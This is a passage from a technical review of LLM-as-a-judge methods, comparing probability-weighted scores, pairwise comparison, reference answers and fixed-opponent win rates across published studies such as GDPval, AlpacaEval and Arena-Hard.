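The other improvement is to ask the judge the same question but extract a finer-grained score from its response. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, first measured how coarse ordinary marks are. They asked 12 models to rate thousands of answers ten times each, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common mark for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time. Marks also clustered near the top of the scale, and some judges averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 for answers that had lost a comparison. The 70-billion-parameter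 Llama 3 model gave the winning and losing answers the same mark in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale, and in 27% on a ten-point scale.

A language model assigns a probability to every mark it might write, and the single mark in its output throws most of that away. The simplest remedy is to take the average of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ i × p(i).

Suppose 8 is the score a judge would most likely give each of two answers. For the first answer, the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the probability-weighted average is 8.2. For the second, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average is 7.8. The ordinary scores would probably tie, but the weighted averages separate the answers without the judge having to see them together.

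Girrbach and colleagues also tried asking "Is this answer good?" and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Both methods matched or beat ordinary marks at picking the preferred answer, by up to 5 percentage points on average, even though the researchers broke ties between ordinary marks at random. But the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they were a poor measure of how good an answer was. For models whose output probabilities were unreliable, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, which recovered some of the lost information.

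These methods need access to a model's probabilities or internals, which companies do not always provide. Without that access, evaluators can average several ordinary scores, which helped in Huang and Zhou's experiment.

### Choosing between them

Comparison seems better than scoring when people judge work that nobody has good criteria for. Human judges differ in severity, and training them to share a scale is expensive. The school studies show that 10 to 15 comparisons per item produce a usable ranking. Comparison also suits a choice between two answers of ordinary quality, such as deciding which of two drafts to send, because a coarse scale will often give both the same score.

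Scoring answers one at a time is the right method for deciding whether an answer is good enough. A company that wants to block unsafe medical advice, for example, needs to know whether each answer is safe, and learning that one dangerous answer is better than another doesn't help. Scoring is also easier to maintain, since a new answer needs only its own score and no comparisons with earlier answers. The scale still needs to be checked against examples graded by people, because a threshold of 6 rejects few answers if the judge rarely gives a lower score.

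The choice is less clear when developers can tune their answers to please the judge, as they can on a public ranking. Comparison has been easier to game in the experiments so far, and having the judge analyse each answer alone before choosing is an easy precaution. Most of those experiments used models that are now two or more years old, and comparing already hurt the stronger judges among them much less. An evaluator with a current model would do better to test both formats on a few hundred answers that people have graded, using the same number of calls for each, than to rely on published results from either side.

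## Showing the judge a reference answer

A judge that can't answer a question itself has nothing to check the candidate answers against, so it has to go by how they read. Someone who can't do long division, for example, can't tell which of two long divisions is right, though they may notice which is neater. Neither comparing answers nor scoring them gives the judge the knowledge it lacks, which is the basic case for showing it a reference answer. The main objection is that most free-form questions have many good answers, and a judge that has seen one of them may mark down the others.

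### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the argument on questions that have definite answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

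Five of the six models also served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and had to say which was more correct. It saw every pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The judge had either no reference, its own answer to the question as the reference, or a human-written one. Each judge had also answered the questions in the test, so the researchers knew which ones it could answer correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the human marks.

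| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
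| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Without ties, these kappas would correspond to about 93% and 58% correct verdicts, compared with 50% for guessing. With a human reference, the kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.83, so a judge who knew the answer could tell those pairs apart. The other four judges showed the same pattern.

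On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, it judged worse with its own answer as the reference than with no reference. This is probably because it was told that the reference is always correct, so it was comparing both candidates with a wrong answer it was meant to trust.

A good reference also made up for a weaker judge. When the judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them.

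*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the simple version of the argument. It had 11 models mark single answers and found, as Krumdick and colleagues did, that judges did much better on questions they could answer themselves. But most of the judges leaned towards marking answers correct. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the largest Llama model marked answers correct about 20 percentage points more often than it should have. This bias causes few errors on easy questions, where most candidate answers are right, but many on hard ones. A judge that simply marks too many answers correct could therefore look as if it depended on its own knowledge.

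Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and judging a candidate's answer to it correctly. After they controlled for whether the candidate was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. So a judge's ability to answer a question is only a rough guide to whether it can grade answers to that question.

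Generosity can't explain the pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues, however, because every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so a judge that rates everything highly gains nothing. A different weakness is that the human markers also had the reference and were instructed to mark as if it were correct. Giving the judge the same reference would therefore raise its agreement with them even if the reference were wrong. I expect this effect to be small here, because the questions had unambiguous answers and the experts had checked the references, but it could be large on open-ended questions.

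### References that models write

Most evaluators can't spend an hour of expert time on each question, so they often have a model write the references. Zheng and colleagues used the judge's own solutions as references.

A judge's own answer works as a reference if the judge can solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues gave judges their own answers as references on MMLU Pro, judging improved only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ between datasets. A judge whose own answer is wrong will mark down candidates that got the question right, so one mistake affects how every candidate is judged. The correlation between answering and judging also became much stronger, exceeding 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. This is almost inevitable, because a judge that marks by its own answers will be right mostly where those answers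 are right.

A stronger model's answers can be wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found 15 of them faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula is half the absolute value of

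0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1) = −3 − 3 = −6,

so the area is 3. The reference had +3 instead of −3 for the middle term, got zero, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge who trusted it would have failed every candidate who could do the sum. These were the questions on which MT-Bench uses references by default, and many evaluators had used the benchmark by then.

To see how much harm a wrong reference does, the researchers edited the human references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. They compared five conditions on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer (which people had confirmed was correct), 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with the wrong reference. A reference taken from a different question gave 0.50, about the same as no reference. Judges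 can apparently ignore an irrelevant text, but a plausible text with one mistake misleads them.

The gap between human references and checked GPT-4o answers is close to the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check a model's answers instead of writing their own, which should take less time. They also warn that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves, especially when they used their own reference or none.

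### Telling the judge how to use the reference

These experiments covered only correctness. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether references help with the broader question of which answer follows an instruction better. They used five sets of answer pairs with human preferences, including MT-Bench and LLMBar-Adversarial. The judges were 11 open models, and GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of them, wrote the references.

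The researchers thought that earlier prompts had wasted the reference by including it without explaining how to use it, so they wrote two prompts with instructions for using it. The RefEval prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and the judge decides which of the two outputs follows the instruction better. The judge should check the facts in each output against the reference, consider why the reference works as an answer, and see how closely each output matches it. It should also penalize an output for material that goes beyond the reference. With the simpler RefMatch prompt, the judge decides which output is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

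| Method | Average accuracy | Adversarial pairs | MT-Bench | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, Shi and colleagues' prompt | 73.7% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 73.3% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o reference, little guidance (LLMBar prompt) | 74.0% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o reference, little guidance (HREF prompt) | 74.8% | 62.3% | 76.5% | 70.8% |
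| RefMatch | 77.7% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 72.9% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% |

Giving the judge a GPT-4o reference with little guidance raised average accuracy by about a point over the researchers' own reference-free prompt. RefEval used the same reference and raised accuracy by more than five points, so most of its gain came from the instructions.

RefMatch did surprisingly well, given that the judge hardly has to think about quality. This makes sense on adversarial pairs, because the decoy is attractive but answers a different question, so it won't look much like a reference that answers the right one. The gain on MT-Bench is less convincing. RefEval reached 76.7% there, but an older prompt with no reference reached 76.5%, so a good part of the apparent improvement comes from a weak baseline.

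Weaker judges mostly gained more. Mistral 7B went from 61.2% with the reference-free prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and one mid-sized Qwen model got slightly worse. A judge that is already about as good as whoever wrote the reference gains little from seeing it. However, Shi and colleagues found that references edited by people improved all the frontier judges they tested on the adversarial pairs, so better references may still help stronger judges.

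References also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Accuracy rose too, so much of the added agreement is presumably on correct judgments. But judges who share a reference will also share its mistakes, so giving several judges the same reference makes them less useful as checks on each other.

The researchers also used the verdicts as training data. A small model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, compared all ten pairs itself, and then trained on the best and worst answer. The Llama version scored 58.7 on Arena-Hard when its verdicts were guided by references from DeepSeek-V3, compared with 53.8 when it judged without them. The references cost about $40. The improvement was clearest on coding and mathematics. It was smaller on creative tasks for one of the two models trained, which is consistent with the concern that a reference is less useful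 where answers can differ.

### Answers written by people

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that best keeps the human verdicts independent of the reference answer. They collected 438 instructions of 11 kinds, each with an answer written by a person. Four people compared each of 1,752 pairs of model answers without seeing the human-written answer, so any benefit from showing that answer to the judge can't come from the judge and the raters having seen the same reference.

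The reference answer brought only a small benefit. Agreement with the raters rose from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 64.8% to 66.4% for GPT-4 Turbo, but fell by about two points for the smallest judge. The raters agreed with each other 67.0% of the time on the same measure, so there was little room for improvement. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks.

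| Task | Llama 70B: no reference | Human reference | GPT-4 Turbo: no reference | Human reference | Raters with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Extracting information | 69.7 | 75.6 | 72.5 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Reasoning about numerical data | 66.8 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| Writing something new | 64.1 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
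| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 62.6 |
| Questions without a supplied text | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 59.5 |
| Summarising | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 71.0 |

Both judges improved on the first three tasks, where the supplied material determines the answer. Results differed between the judges on the other tasks. A human reference made Llama worse at judging brainstorming and summarising, as one would expect if the reference is only one of many good answers, but GPT-4 Turbo did as well or better on both. Llama improved by six points on new writing, such as poems, which has more acceptable answers than any other task. With about 160 pairs per task on average, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, so only the larger ones deserve much weight.

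For every judge, human-written references were better guides than references written by GPT-4 Turbo. This advantage applies only when human answers are used as references, since the same judges strongly preferred model answers when comparing them directly with human answers.

On questions about a supplied text, even ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, agreed with the raters 70.3% of the time when it compared candidates with the human answer. Both judges agreed with the raters less often when they had no reference. If a question has essentially one right answer, a crude comparison with that answer can be more accurate than a sophisticated judge working without it.

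### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer can help only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asking 13 judges whether candidates agreed with the replacements, a task that requires no knowledge of the facts. In one example, the reference and the candidate both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the candidate incorrect.

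GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% with the original reference answers to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. A judge that rejected every candidate answer would have scored 50%. The failures were concentrated in candidates that matched the replacement, which suggests that GPT-4o rejected them because they contradicted its own knowledge. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the procedure. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not eliminate the drop.

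Lee and colleagues say that larger models are no better, which seems right within a family of models. But GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. The ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version trained to reason at length fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. This suggests that training a model to reason helps a good deal, even though prompting it to reason does not.

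Overriding the reference is a mistake only when the reference is right. A judge should follow an up-to-date reference if a fact has changed since its training, but it should ignore a reference that is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o ignore wrong references several times. In one case the reference had confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, a type of American savings account. GPT-4o pointed out the confusion and passed a candidate answer that had them the right way round. Judges that follow references more faithfully will make fewer mistakes of the kind Lee and colleagues found, but they will be less likely to catch a bad reference.

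Newer models seem to defer to the reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Showing the models official solutions brought their marks closer to the human ones and improved their ranking of the answers. Showing them false solutions made the marks less accurate but left the ranking intact.

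This result doesn't show that a judge with a false solution can still pick the better of two answers to the same question. Each question in the experiment had one answer, so the ranking was of answers to different questions. A false solution that lowers most marks by a similar amount would leave that ranking unchanged. Pairwise comparison also needs only the order, but it compares answers to the same question, and the one that shares the solution's mistake has an obvious advantage.

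### Good answers that the reference leaves out

A correct reference can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Take the pothos with yellow leaves and soil that is always wet. The gardener's reference is still "Water it less often and let the soil dry out between waterings." Suppose there are two new candidates:

- **Candidate 1:** "Check that the pot has drainage holes. Without them, water collects at the bottom however little you give. Move the plant to a pot that drains."
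- **Candidate 2:** "Water it less often and let the soil dry out a bit. Double the plant food until the leaves turn green again."

Candidate 1 is the better answer. It addresses a likely reason the soil stays wet, while candidate 2 adds advice that could damage already unhealthy roots. A judge who knows about houseplants and has no reference would probably choose candidate 1.

Under RefMatch, the judge must choose the candidate more similar to the reference. The reference recommends watering less and letting the soil dry. Candidate 2 includes both recommendations and candidate 1 includes neither, so candidate 2 wins. RefEval gives the judge more discretion, because the judge also considers factual accuracy. But the reference doesn't mention plant food, so it doesn't help the judge spot the bad advice about it. Everything in candidate 1 goes beyond the reference, so the reference counts against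 all of it. A judge using the reference as an answer key would probably fail candidate 1.

Adding drainage to the reference would keep candidate 1 from losing, but another good answer might suggest a brighter window. A list of references can cover the likely answers to a factual question but will always leave out some good advice.

Even for factual questions, the lists of reference answers leave out some correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 998 answers to trivia and search questions from a dataset that had marked each answer correct or incorrect by whether it agreed with such a list. People then checked the facts behind 400 of the answers without seeing the list. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

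Language-model judges that saw only the references had the same problem. Three versions of such a judge were tested, all using the recent reasoning model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored correct answers an average of 0.16 to 0.20 below full marks, but gave wrong answers only 0.03 to 0.07. In one case, a judge gave a correct answer zero because the references were out of date.

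Feng and colleagues propose treating agreement and disagreement with a reference differently, since agreement is good evidence that an answer is right but disagreement is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Their grader accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it also contains a serious error. If the answer doesn't match, the grader uses a short factual note that a model compiled from Wikipedia without seeing the answer. This reduced the shortfall on correct answers to 0.08, though the grader gave wrong answers slightly more credit than most of the other judges did.

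The same rule would help with the pothos. After finding that candidate 1 doesn't match the reference, the judge would look up whether a pot without drainage can cause yellow leaves before deciding against that candidate. It would also check the plant food. The method has only been tested on short factual answers, and it would be harder to apply to advice, where there may be nothing to look up.

### One acceptable answer or many

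*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) proposes that showing the judge a reference answer helps when the question has a single right answer, but does harm when the reference is one of many good answers. This rule comes from an October 2026 study that used the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, throughout and changed only the information it was given.

FRANK was the case with many acceptable answers. It is a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. Every article also comes with a correct, human-written summary. The judge looked for errors in 632 sentences under four conditions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

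| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 95% | 85% |
| News article | 0.769 | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 93% | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference summary alone worked no better than giving it nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors, not to miss real errors. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to two good summaries of an article selecting different facts, so the judge flags true sentences about things the reference left out. They also suggest that checking one summary against another is easier than finding the right passage in an article, which may be why the judge relied on the reference even when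 it had both, but they present this as interpretation.

HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, supplied the questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw the passage containing the facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the passage. Part of the reference's advantage over the passage is automatic, because a correct answer more or less repeats the reference. The fairer comparison is the share of invented answers the judge caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

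Another result from the same questions suggests that a judge without a reference may supply its own. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it was shown the question and the answer, and 20% when it was shown the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to form its own idea of the answer, which it then used as a reference. This is only a possibility, because the two prompts also differed in wording. It would fit the trouble GPT-4o had with questions it couldn't answer.

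The rule is plausible and agrees with much of the other evidence. The models that marked structured physics questions better with an official solution did not rank essays any better with marking guidance. Giving them marked example essays brought their average mark close to the human average, but Yeadon and colleagues found that their ranking still had almost no relation to the human ranking. Under the rule, narrow references, such as a note of whether a claim in the user's message is true, are also preferable to complete model answers.

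But the test has not been run on pairs. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the judge examined one output at a time and decided whether it contained an error. When a judge compares two summaries that each contain two true facts missing from the reference, it may penalize both equally and still choose the right one. The harm comes when one candidate happens to resemble the reference and the other doesn't, as with the pothos. How often that happens depends on how the candidates were produced.

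The pairwise results don't show the harm that FRANK would suggest. RefEval raised accuracy on pairs of summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a human reference lowered Llama's agreement on summaries by one point but raised GPT-4 Turbo's by more than two. These judges were deciding which summary was better overall. A reference may help with that by showing what a good summary should include, even if it helps little in checking whether each sentence is true.

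The rule is a reasonable guess for pairs of open-ended answers. To test it properly, researchers would need to have the judge compare the same pairs with and without a reference, on tasks chosen for how many good answers they allow, and check its verdicts against those of people who had not seen the reference. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is close to this design, but it would need many more pairs per task to detect differences of a few points.

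## Using the reference answer as a fixed opponent

A reference answer can also serve as the opponent. When every candidate faces the same opponent, evaluators can list the candidates by win rate.

The main reason to use a fixed opponent is that it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts takes 231 × 750 = 173,250 comparisons, but comparing 21 of them with the remaining one takes only 15,750. Adding another model takes 750 more comparisons with a fixed opponent and 16,500 with all pairs.

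If a person wrote the opponent's answers, the win rate is also meaningful on its own. A 60% win rate against a professional's work is easier to interpret than the same rate against another model, which means little to anyone who hasn't used that model.

### Human opponents, from summaries to paid work

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had people compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters themselves. A year later, OpenAI tested WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering, on questions from a Reddit forum. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same search tool 56% of the time, and to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. A win rate against human answers therefore depends a good deal on whose answers are used.

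*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) uses professionals' work as the opponent. This OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product for each. One accounting task, for example, concerns the profit and loss of a music tour. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

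The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and any source files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work.

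The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model's work could have favoured it or marked it down.

In the 2025 GDPval results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI seems to have published no newer figure, since an EconoTimes article on GPT-6 Astra's test scores (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for that model.

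These percentages count a tie as a full success, so a model that equals the experts scores above 50% if there are any ties. If 20% of comparisons were ties and the two sides were equally good, each would win 40%, and the model would score 60%. In general, a model equal to the experts scores (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was further from parity than the 2.4-point gap to 50%. The correction hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9%. An equal model would reach that score only if 70% of comparisons were ties, so GPT-5.5 was clearly better than the human opponents on these tasks.

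Win rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which a single figure doesn't show. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text tasks and 46% on PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues praise its document formatting and slide layout, which may explain part of the gap. They also warn that the plain text tasks come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause.

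Model judges would make the grading much cheaper. OpenAI trained one that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Its researchers still recommend human graders. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Gemini model compared AI work with the same expert references and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Model judges may also be biased, since those in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues strongly preferred model answers to human ones.

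### Model opponents in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Using a model's answers as the opponent costs much less than using professionals' work. AlpacaEval takes its 805 prompts from five earlier collections of instructions, and a version of GPT-4 judges each candidate's answer against one from GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its second version has 500 difficult prompts, such as software engineering problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative writing prompts.

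Evaluators can store the opponent's answers, which keeps the opponent the same even after its developer withdraws the model. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several of these benchmarks and includes stored answers from common opponents. The judge is harder to preserve. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which evaluators had used as a judge with both benchmarks, so nobody will be able to rerun those evaluations exactly.

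Even with the same prompts and opponent, results depend on how the judge reports its verdict. JudgeArena's judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software turns the scores into a probability that the candidate is better:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−0.3 × (candidate's score − opponent's score))).

When the judge scores the candidate 8 and the reference answer 6, JudgeArena gives the candidate 0.65 of a win. The candidate would get a full win if the judge only picked a winner. Lushtaku and colleagues therefore warn against comparing JudgeArena's results with the benchmarks' published rankings.

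Researchers also use these benchmarks to compare training methods. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed a variation on a standard method and tested whether it was better than the original, using AlpacaEval's raw win rates and its length-controlled ones, which adjust for longer answers. These win rates measure how models trained with each method did against GPT-4 Turbo, so using them to compare the two methods with each other requires an extra assumption.

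### What two win rates imply

Suppose model A beats the opponent 70% of the time and model B beats it 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are the ratio of their odds against the opponent:

(0.70/0.30)/(0.60/0.40) = 2.33/1.50 = 1.56.

Odds of 1.56 to 1 mean that A should beat B 1.56/2.56 = 61% of the time. The same ten-point difference implies a larger advantage near the top of the scale. If A beats the reference 95% of the time and B beats it 85% of the time, the model predicts that A beats B 77% of the time.

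We can also derive the 61% by counting prompts, if there are no ties and each model's result on a prompt is independent of the other's. A beats the opponent while B loses to it on 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of prompts, and B wins while A loses on 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%. The models' results therefore differ on 46% of prompts, and A does better on 28/46 = 61% of those. On the other 54%, both win or both lose, so the results don't show which answer was better.

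The prediction depends heavily on the independence assumption. For example, out of 100 prompts, A might beat the opponent on the same 60 as B and on ten more. A is then better than B on those ten, but either could be better on the other 90. A could beat B on anywhere from 10% to 100% of prompts, and the judge's verdicts would still be consistent. Real results usually fall well inside that range, but the two win rates alone aren't enough to tell where.

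### When a judge's preferences run in a circle

Comparing A and B by their separate win rates also assumes that verdicts are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to the opponent and the opponent to B will prefer A to B. A judge can break this rule while applying sensible criteria. For example, a judge who compares answers about the yellowing pothos on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer A to the opponent, the opponent to B, and B to A.

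| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

Suppose answer A beats answer B on accuracy and warmth, B beats answer C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. If B is the fixed opponent, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C even though the judge prefers C to A when it compares them directly.

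*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* looked for such circles among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4% of prompts for three clearly different models and on 8.5% for three models of similar quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, however different the models were.

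Position bias caused part of the problem, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it affected more than 96% of prompts. But some circles remained on prompts where GPT-4 Turbo's preference did not change with the order of the answers. Among the changes to the instructions, adding a checklist slightly reduced the number of circles, while asking for step-by-step reasoning and allowing ties both increased it.

Averaging over prompts removed the cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Over 805 prompts, each of these figures has a margin of error of up to about three points, so chance may explain much of that gap.

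The researchers then ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the opponent once. Only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the places of 61% of models on average. The 20% figure comes from a strict test, because two neighbours that swap places even once both fail it, but the results do show that a model's exact place on such a list means little.

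Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman rank correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964 with length control and from 0.814 to 0.854 without it, so adjusting for length helped more than replacing the fixed opponent. The researchers also tried a tournament that reduces the number of comparisons by choosing each new model's opponents from the current standings. For a list of 20 models, it needs five opponents instead of 19, and it agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full set of pairs did.

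### Why the strongest model makes a poor opponent

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied which model an evaluator should choose as the fixed opponent. They had each of five open models judge every pair among 22 models on all 750 prompts of the second Arena-Hard, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. This let them treat any of the 22 as the fixed opponent, rank the models by their results against it, and check how closely that ranking matched the one from all pairs.

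They measured the match with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. I calculated the number of reversed pairs from tau. The last column shows the share of cases the researchers call informative, meaning that two candidates got different verdicts against the opponent on the same prompt.

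| Opponent | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Reversed pairs, out of 231 | Tau with human ranking | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was almost as bad. Models from the middle of the ranking worked best. Elsewhere the paper gives this judge's range as 0.983 to 0.844, with the same gap between best and worst. o3 was the worst opponent for all five judges. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge and o3 as opponent, tau fell to 0.662, or 39 reversed pairs.

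Very strong or very weak opponents work badly because their results are too predictable. If k of n candidates beat the opponent on a prompt, the prompt separates k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 21 candidates, an opponent that beats ten and loses to eleven separates 110 of the 210 pairs. An opponent that loses to only two separates 38, and one that beats everyone separates none. As the opponent, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

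It still separated 45% of pairs overall, presumably because the researchers counted a narrow loss and a heavy loss as different verdicts. A plain win rate counts both simply as losses, so it would separate even fewer pairs.

The pattern also held on AlpacaEval, where the researchers tested 11 models. Using Mixtral 8x22B as the opponent reversed one of the 55 pairs, using a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo reversed six, and using Falcon 40B, a weak model, reversed 11.

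A ranking that agrees with the all-pairs ranking can still be wrong. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, so it put about a quarter of pairs in the opposite order. Rankings based on a single opponent had an average tau of 0.480. Comparing all pairs therefore took 11 times as much work for almost no improvement in agreement with humans, while avoiding o3 as the opponent improved it a lot.

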